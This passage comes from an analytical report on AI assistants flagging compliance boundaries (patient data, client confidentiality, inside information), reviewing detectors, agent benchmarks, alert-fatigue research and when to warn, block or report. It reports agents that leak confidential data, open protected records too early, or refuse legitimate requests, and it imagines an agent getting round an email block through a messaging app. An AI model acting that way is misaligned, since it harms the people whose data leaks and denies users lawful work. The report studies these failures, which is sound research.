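The study also had 85 people mark what they would hide. They hid 89.4% of the items that the researchers considered always sensitive, but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Some people hid nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any. A detector trained on such judgements can't satisfy everyone, which is another reason to base flags on a written rule. The documents also came without a user or a request, so a good score doesn't show that a model can tell when sending a document would break a rule. Brynjólfsson and colleagues point out that an ordinary-looking quarterly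 report becomes sensitive if the first line marks it as an internal memo.

### Language models that judge context

A language model can assess the setting of an information flow as well as its wording. The software first collects whose information it is, what it reveals, who is sending it, who will receive it and on what conditions. It passes these details to the model with the applicable norms, and the model judges whether the flow is appropriate. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) uses a model in this way and instructs it to consider what the information means, whatever its sensitivity label. This helps with a word such as "HIV", which is harmless in a question about treatment guidelines but highly sensitive in a patient's history.

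*PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites CI-Bench, an earlier test with 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails, in which models made much better judgements when the researchers stated the relevant norm.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply a legal rule when given both the rule and the facts. The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as credit-scoring tools, with breaches of the EU's AI Act built into about two-thirds of them. Six people with legal training shared the marking, with three rating each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the Act. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the human raters' median on all but 7 excerpts.

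Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts' median in 54.2% of cases and a lower one in 1.7%. A lenient compliance assistant would miss boundaries. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but agreed less well with the experts on the other measures.

Current models would probably do better, but the experts also disagreed with one another. For one credit-scoring system, two gave the highest rating for compliance and the third gave the lowest. A better model can't remove that sort of disagreement, because there is no settled answer. The task was also easier than flagging a compliance risk, because the researchers told each model which article to apply and gave it a full description of the system. The physician's prompt, by contrast, mentions neither HIPAA nor her hospital's contract.

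In the largest test on real conversations, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) audited health-privacy risk in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Software first replaced names, places and similar details with placeholders. An open model running offline, Llama 3.3 70B, then sorted any health information in the users' messages into seven categories and scored the privacy risk from 1 to 5. It found personal health information in 21.31% of conversations and a high or extreme risk (4 or 5) in 3.62%.

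Two researchers checked 200 of the model's judgements and found 94% of them correct. They drew this sample from across the health categories, so it shows how often the model was right when it found health information, but gives little idea of how much it missed. If the model overlooked health information in 2% of the roughly 141,000 conversations it cleared, that would be about 2,800 conversations.

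The audit also measured privacy risk, which is different from compliance risk. One of the paper's examples is a message from a 28-year-old woman in Mumbai who has just tested positive for dengue fever. She breaks no rule by telling ChatGPT about her own illness, but her doctor might breach his duty of confidentiality by typing the same facts into a consumer account. The model gave the message a risk score of 4, and it could not have distinguished the two cases without information about who was typing.

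### Retrieving the employer's policy

A general model is unlikely to have information about which assistant a particular hospital has approved for discharge letters and which for research. The usual solution is retrieval, in which software searches the employer's documents and gives the relevant passages to the model.

PwC Germany uses this method in a chatbot for staff with questions about risk and quality rules. An employee might ask how far the ban on selling tax advice to certain audit clients extends. *Advancing Risk and Quality Assurance* (Hillebrand, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes the chatbot and reports tests of it.

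1. The software splits the firm's policies and outside regulations into short, overlapping passages.
2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a question arrives, it searches for passages with similar meanings and for passages that share the same words.
4. It merges the two sets of results and gives extra weight to the firm's own documents.
5. A language model writes an answer from the best passages, cites a source for each fact and is under instructions to admit when the passages don't contain the answer.

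Thirteen experts helped write 124 questions with model answers. GPT-4o graded the chatbot's answers, and its grades correlated fairly well (0.70) with the experts' own. The best version averaged 3.79 out of 5 for its answers and 2.90 for the passages it retrieved. The simplest version scored 3.72 for its answers, so the improvements the paper calls substantial were small.

The low score for retrieval is more worrying for an assistant that raises flags than for one that only answers questions, as PwC's chatbot does. When the search misses the right passage, the model may fall back on general knowledge and give an answer that is right about the law but wrong about the firm's stricter rule. An auditor who asks about the ban on tax advice already suspects a problem, but an assistant that raises flags also has to alert auditors who haven't noticed one. When an auditor asks for help with an ordinary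 task, such as drafting a client proposal, the software would have to search for rules the auditor hasn't mentioned.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes that a person responsible for policy, rather than the model, decide in advance who may receive each document. The software then reads a label that records the decision. This approach is predictable and easy to audit, and it suits a law firm's stored files. It is less useful for a sentence a physician has just typed, because nobody has labelled it.

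### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false flags if protected data are rare. Suppose staff send 1,000 prompts and 30 of them contain protected data. A detector that catches 90% of those 30 raises 27 correct flags. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 970, it raises about 48 false ones, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

The share of flags that are correct is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of prompts that contain protected data, c is the share of those prompts that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. Here p is 0.03, c is 0.9 and f is 0.05.

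Catching all 30 would barely help, because the 48 false flags would remain. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts instead of 5%, only about 10 flags would be false and nearly three-quarters of all flags would be right. That share also depends heavily on who is using the assistant. With the original detector, almost nine in ten flags would be right in an emergency department where 300 of every 1,000 prompts contain protected data, compared with about one in twenty in an office where only 3 do. To estimate how many false flags to expect, an employer therefore needs to know how often its own staff's prompts contain protected data, as well as the supplier's accuracy figures.

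A flag can correctly detect protected data, which is the only test applied so far, and still be a false alarm because no rule is at stake. If all 1,000 prompts go through a workspace the hospital has approved for patient data under a suitable contract, the 27 correct detections are probably false alarms too, at least as warnings about disclosure. In a consumer account, the same 27 would be well worth raising. Checking the account's contract could therefore prevent more false alarms than using a much better detector.

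### Assistants that act

An agent can also cross a compliance boundary while carrying out a task. Suppose the physician asks one to send Mr Reyes's discharge summary to his family doctor. The agent searches the hospital's records, opens some of them, writes a message and sends it. It could cross a boundary by opening another patient's record or by including a psychiatric note that the family doctor has no reason to see. A lawyer's agent could cross one by filing a brief before she has reviewed it. An agent needs a check before each step as well as at the original request, because it comes across most of the sensitive information later.

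In one task from Zhao and Lin's test, an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy keeps the recipient's bank details confidential until someone has verified the recipient. A careful agent reads the policy and opens the bank details only after confirming that the recipient has been verified. Another agent might open everything at once, discover that verification has failed and rightly refuse to pay, but it would already have broken the policy by reading the bank details.

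To pass a pair of cases, an agent had to complete the permitted request and do nothing forbidden in the other case, so an agent that refused everything would fail. Across 100 pairs, the best of 11 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon was effectively tied at 59.3%. Gemini never took a forbidden action such as making a payment, but it opened protected records too early in 34.3% of the forbidden cases. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did that, but it refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. Across all models, 78.3% of violations were records opened too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence.

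The researchers chose some of these tasks because earlier models had struggled with them, so the failure rates don't predict how agents behave in an ordinary office. A separate experiment tested a possible remedy, a checklist of about sixty words that named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether those conditions held. On 12 tasks with protected records, the checklist raised four models' success rates from a range of 30.6% to 86.1% to a range of 97.2% to 100%. The experiment was small, and across all 24 tasks only one model's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Someone also had to work out beforehand which rules applied. A hospital could do that for its most common tasks, but probably not for every request a physician might make.

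*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents pass on to other people. It tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks involving email, documents, calendars and similar applications. Each task included information that the agent should not pass on under laws such as HIPAA, GDPR or the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an American law on financial privacy. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and the agent sent the hiring manager details from a confidential background check.

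The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. These rates don't reflect everyday use either, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. They also worded the instructions to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a message that the reader could understand without other documents. The comparisons are more informative. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences, so, like the text detectors, they do worse with information that doesn't look like an identifier. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 32.5% to 43.6% in different agent software, so an employer can't judge an agent by its model alone.

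A model that recognises a boundary when asked about it may still cross it while carrying out a task. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research in which models often behaved differently as agents than when they answered direct questions about privacy. This is a good reason to check an agent's actions separately, even if the agent can explain the rule.

None of these tests involved professionals at work, and few behavioural studies examine how professionals use agents. Hu and colleagues leave the compliance problems of agents to future research. It is therefore unclear how often lawyers read what an agent is about to file, or whether physicians would notice which records it had opened. A physician would see a message to the wrong doctor in her sent mail, but a record that the agent opened and never mentioned might appear only in the hospital's access log.

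## Whether to warn, redact, block or escalate

Software that detects a compliance boundary must also respond suitably. Suppose the emergency physician has typed Mr Reyes's name, age and medication into a public chatbot and is about to press Enter. The software could respond in six ways.

| Response | What happens | Who decides what to do next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message tells her that the prompt names a patient and that no agreement covers the account | The physician | She can ignore it |
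| Question | The software asks whether the hospital has approved this account for patient data, and waits | The physician | She may answer wrongly |
| Automatic redaction | The software replaces identifying details before sending the prompt | The software, unless she can undo it | It can remove facts the task needs and miss others |
| Refusal | The software blocks the prompt, or the assistant declines to answer | The software | It stops some lawful work |
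| Log entry | The prompt goes through, and the software records the time and the kind of data | Nobody, until someone reads the log | It prevents nothing |
| Report | The hospital's privacy officer receives a message about her prompt | The privacy officer | It can accuse her wrongly |

A flag is either a notice or a question, and it leaves the decision with the physician. Software can also combine responses. For example, it might show a notice offering to replace the patient's name with a placeholder, then make a log entry if the physician declines.

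### Designs that came out of interviews

Hu and colleagues propose alerts that suit the user's profession and task, and software that removes personal details and trade secrets as the user enters them. They also want assistants to guide users through risky tasks with checklists and standard procedures, and to leave users the final say over any suggestion. In their longer paper, they add that each role should have its own checklist, and predict that redacting sensitive information before it reaches the model would greatly ease professionals' anxiety about data security.

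Hu and colleagues tested none of these proposals, and their interviews are stronger evidence that people need help than that these proposals would work. A checklist could feel as burdensome as the constant filtering that one participant complained about. Automatic redaction would save people from disguising prompts by hand, but it has the same limits.

A checklist can appear every time a lawyer starts a certain kind of task, so unlike an alert, it doesn't depend on a detector flagging a risk. The drawback is that people learn to tick boxes without reading them.

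### The argument for flagging

The argument that assistants should flag compliance boundaries has four premises:

1. Professionals miss boundaries while they are typing.
2. The assistant can detect them.
3. A flag at that moment changes what people do.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of interrupting people and of driving some of them to other tools.

There is some direct evidence that people miss boundaries. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a simulated ChatGPT between March and June 2025 for tasks that included summarising emails and searching contracts. The researchers had hidden names, social security numbers and other sensitive details in the material, and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign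 of thinking about privacy. One student left out some details at first but had stopped by the later tasks, and the last barely used the chatbot.

Students handling invented data have little to lose, so a lawyer who calls a leak professional suicide should be more alert than they are. Many professionals also know about a boundary and cross it anyway, as some employees do under a ban, and they learn nothing new from a flag. But even a lawyer who knows the rule can miss a date of birth on page nine of a contract she is pasting in. The premise that professionals overlook sensitive data is therefore plausible for long documents, but weak for a physician who types a patient's name herself.

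The premise about detection faces the problems of accuracy and missing context described in the previous section. People may also treat the absence of a flag as clearance. In the students' second session, a panel flagged six kinds of detail, such as names and addresses, but was designed to leave out health and financial information. Only one student looked for anything the panel had missed. Four others noticed such details, or suspected there were some, and did nothing about them, although the panel included a note that its list might be incomplete.

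Almost none of these students had protected anything in the first session, so the panel did not make them more careless. Four started leaving out some details by hand after seeing it. But a lawyer who normally reads through a document before pasting it might stop doing so if they rely on the panel. Software could reduce this risk by stating what it has checked, for example "names and dates only".

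### Experiments on warnings and redaction

The largest of these experiments on whether flags change behaviour, *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), had 188 participants. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, a topic on which candidates may have something to hide. Afterwards, one group could edit its answers freely. A second group could also edit freely, but the software highlighted identifying details and suggested a replacement for each, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". The control group could not edit its answers.

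The group that received suggestions removed 41.2% of its identifying details. The group that edited without help ended up with 2.6% more identifying details than it started with, because some people added to their answers. Giving people a chance to reconsider was therefore not enough to reduce identifying details. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the highlighting and how much from the one-click replacement, so a hospital that shows only a warning can't assume it will get the same result.

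Both groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, which suggests that an employer can't judge such a tool by asking staff whether they feel safer. The suggestions also helped least for the quarter of participants who had disclosed the most. These participants began with about 13 identifying details each and removed only 36% of them on average.

The suggestions hardly affected the quality of the answers, which averaged 4.95 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 4.92 in the control group. However, Li and colleagues measured how useful the answers were to researchers. An interview participant loses nothing by making her employer's name vaguer, but a physician who makes a symptom vaguer when asking an AI assistant may get worse advice.

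*Rescriber*, an earlier study by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), is closer to ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built a browser extension that highlights personal details in a ChatGPT prompt before the user sends it. The user can replace a detail with a placeholder or make it more general, and the extension restores the original names in the answer on screen. Twelve ChatGPT users tried it on sample prompts and one of their own, and 84% of their attempts produced an answer that satisfied them.

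GPT-4o rated answers to the redacted prompts about equal to answers to the unredacted ones for emails and letters, but somewhat lower for a table of data full of placeholders. The study shows that people can work with redacted prompts, but it had no group without the extension, so it doesn't measure how much less people disclose when they use it.

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' panel offered similar choices. Three of the ten students disguised everything it flagged, five disguised some of it and two disguised nothing. Everyone used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change from the first session.

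Their reasons are more worrying for professional work than these numbers. One student said she was more careful with her own contact details than with someone else's, which she called "not good". Another stopped disguising anything once he had opted out of model training and switched off the chatbot's memory. A physician who did the same with patient details would still be making an unauthorised disclosure, because opting out of training doesn't create a business associate agreement.

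All these participants were handling their own details or invented ones. The experiments are good evidence that a specific flag with an easy remedy changes what people type, at least while researchers are watching, but weaker evidence about how a tired lawyer would protect a client's details. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that seven participants who used a similar panel said it had made them more cautious, but this effect is self-reported and may not last.

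### Interruptions and overridden alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts professionals. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing system may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji et al., 2025) reviewed 69 studies of such alerts, and 58 reported better prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials reported an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs, so the overall figure probably overstates how well the alerts work. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

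The main objection to adding more alerts is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop considering them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research in which doctors overrode a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions. It also describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system, and a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the new version kept all the clinically significant alerts, they would have made up about one in three, compared with about one in twelve before.

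*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who saw more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who saw fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports, and busy wards may produce both more alerts and less attention. It is still plausible that frequent alerts reduce vigilance. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true alarms as well.

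A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless, though. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because she already knows of an exception. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. An employer that wants to know whether its flags work would therefore have to examine a sample of overrides rather than just count them.

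Narrow alerts can also keep people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about certain painkillers for patients with a gene variant that affects how the body breaks them down. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the yearly share stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. Emergency doctors accepted 72 of 75, while rheumatologists accepted fewer than half. Doctors accepted only 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, perhaps because they knew these patients had tolerated them.

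Prescribing alerts are an imperfect guide to compliance flags because a doctor usually has to order drugs through the hospital's system, but she can easily enter a flagged prompt into another AI tool on her phone. None of these studies measured how often people switch tools because of a flag, so the fourth premise is the least certain.

Needless flags are most dangerous in a tool the hospital has approved, because they could drive the physician to a consumer account and so cause the kind of disclosure they were meant to prevent. The evidence therefore supports a few specific flags rather than a flag on every name. It favours using them mainly on accounts without a suitable contract, each with a fix the physician can apply in seconds.

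### Where the check has to run

A warning from the provider's server comes too late to prevent a disclosure, because the server can analyse Mr Reyes's history only after receiving it. If the model then refuses to answer, she loses its help even though his history has already been disclosed. To prevent the disclosure, the check has to run on her device or on a system the hospital controls.

Both are feasible. The students' panel ran in the browser and held each message after they clicked send, before it went to OpenAI. A hospital could also offer the assistant through its own web page, which would check each prompt before passing it on. Either version can look up which accounts the hospital has approved. Neither can protect a prompt on her personal phone unless she installs the software there or the provider builds a local check into its app.

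A model small enough to run on an ordinary computer may miss more disclosures than a larger one. Zhou and colleagues tested their extension with Llama 3 8B, which can run on a home computer, and with GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Participants removed an average of 4.1 disclosures with the small model and 8.0 with the large one. But the GPT-4o version sent OpenAI the prompt, including any sensitive information in it, to identify what should be removed.

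Participants rated the two versions about equally, so they apparently couldn't tell how much the small model had missed. Both models are old, and current small models probably do better. An employer should still measure what its own detector misses.

A late warning can still stop the physician from adding more details and prompt her to contact the privacy officer. When a suitable contract already permits the provider to receive the data, a check on the server is early enough for most other purposes, such as stopping an agent from emailing the wrong person.

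### Refusal under developers' rules

Developers have published rules for when their models should refuse or stop. Microsoft released a draft code for its in-house models on 14 September 2026, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft should guide development from 2027. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

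Suppose the physician asks an agent to send Mr Reyes's discharge summary to his family doctor, and the hospital's email system blocks the attachment. If the agent's only goal were to finish the task, it might paste the summary into a messaging app. Microsoft's rule would require it to leave the task unfinished. It should then tell the physician that the summary wasn't sent, because otherwise she may assume that the family doctor has it.

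The rule is sound for agents, since the person who set up a restriction often has information the agent lacks. But it covers only the model's own actions, so it doesn't settle what should happen when the user is about to break a rule. It also doesn't help a model identify which rules apply, and a model that is unsure may fail lawful tasks, as even the best agent in Zhao and Lin's test often did.

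Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* reports that Claude can act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse harmful requests, even from Anthropic. Pasting in a patient's history to get clearer discharge instructions is hardly harmful in that sense. Rather than refuse, the assistant should probably explain the privacy problem and help with a version that leaves out the patient's details.

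Hospitals have also learned that blocking can cause harm. Bell and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe an antibiotic together with warfarin, the blood thinner that Mr Reyes takes. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, others stopped warfarin by mistake, and the trial ended early. A block is safest when staff have another way to do the work.

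### Reports to a supervisor

One reason to tell compliance staff about a disclosure is that the hospital can't assess it otherwise. Compliance staff can also see patterns that a single physician can't. If 40 physicians trigger the same flag in a month, the hospital probably lacks a tool they need.

Koch, a commentator quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, says that well-structured internal reporting systems reduce misconduct and help organisations detect risks early. But he was discussing channels that employees of AI companies use to raise concerns themselves, which is a different situation from an AI assistant reporting the employee who uses it.

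One argument against reporting is that it can spread confidential information. A report that quotes the prompt passes Mr Reyes's history to another person. In a law firm, it could reveal a client's secrets to a partner whom the firm has deliberately kept off the matter, and in a bank it could let more people learn about a takeover.

Errors also matter more in a report than in a flag. With the detector in the previous section's example, about two-thirds of reports would concern harmless prompts. A false flag delays the physician by a few seconds, but a false report may lead to an interview with her manager and some damage to her reputation.

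Escalation may also reduce trust. A physician who expects to be reported may use AI on her phone instead, or stop asking the assistant whether something is allowed. Hu and colleagues warn that encouraging employees to report violations can create distrust when they fear retaliation or never hear what came of a report.

Employers can meet some of these objections. A report could leave out the text and give only the time, the tool and the kind of data, and the software could first give the physician a day to report the disclosure herself. Leaving out the text protects the patient, and the delay lets the physician correct some errors, though the privacy officer then has to ask her what she typed. These changes do less for trust, because staff still know that the software may report them. None of the experiments on flags included a report to a supervisor, so there is no figure for how many people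 would switch tools in response.

Whoever is right about internal reports, the employer should make the decision and announce its policy in advance. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution takes a similar position. It asks Claude to raise concerns openly or decline to take part. For now, it also asks Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, partly because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough. Claude may use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has set up.

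### A client memo, a referral letter and unpublished results

Suppose a lawyer wants help with a memo on whether her client, a restaurant owner, should settle a former manager's claim. If she uses a tool that her firm has approved for client material, the software doesn't need to flag the client's name. If the tool learns from its inputs, the software should prompt her to confirm that the client has given informed consent, but only once per matter. If a court order bars part of the file from AI systems, the firm's software should block those documents, because the lawyer cannot waive the order.

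In a consumer account, the software should hold the prompt, point out the confidential details and offer to open the firm's tool. Redaction is second best because the memo depends on facts that may identify the restaurant. When the draft comes back, a notice listing the citations that the software couldn't match to a real case gives the lawyer something specific to check, unlike a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. An automatic report would spread the client's secrets for little benefit, so a log entry with the time and matter number is usually enough.

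The physician is writing a letter to refer Mr Reyes to a cardiologist, and it has to include his name and the correct warfarin dose. In the hospital's approved workspace, the software should let these details through without a warning. If she has attached his whole record, it could ask whether the cardiologist needs the psychiatric notes. The software may redact his name if it restores it afterwards, but it should never redact drugs or doses.

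If she opens a public chatbot on a hospital computer, the hospital should block the prompt and link to the approved tool. If it has none, it could offer a blank referral template so that Mr Reyes doesn't wait longer for his appointment. If the history has already gone to a consumer account, a report to the privacy officer is easier to justify than in the lawyer's case, because the hospital has a legal duty to assess the disclosure. The report should go only to that officer, not to her head of department.

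An analyst at a bank has a client company's quarterly results three days before publication and wants a summary. Removing the company's name does little, since the figures may identify it, and replacing the figures with placeholders would leave nothing to summarise. The bank should stop her from entering the results into any tool it has not approved for inside information, with no override, because a leak cannot be undone and a mistaken block would delay her by at most three days. An approved tool should let her work and log who has seen the figures.

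If the results have already reached an outside account, the software should alert the bank's compliance staff at once. They may have to warn the client, because the EU's Market Abuse Regulation can require a company to publish inside information as soon as it can no longer keep it confidential. The alert should refer to the client by a code name and leave out the figures.
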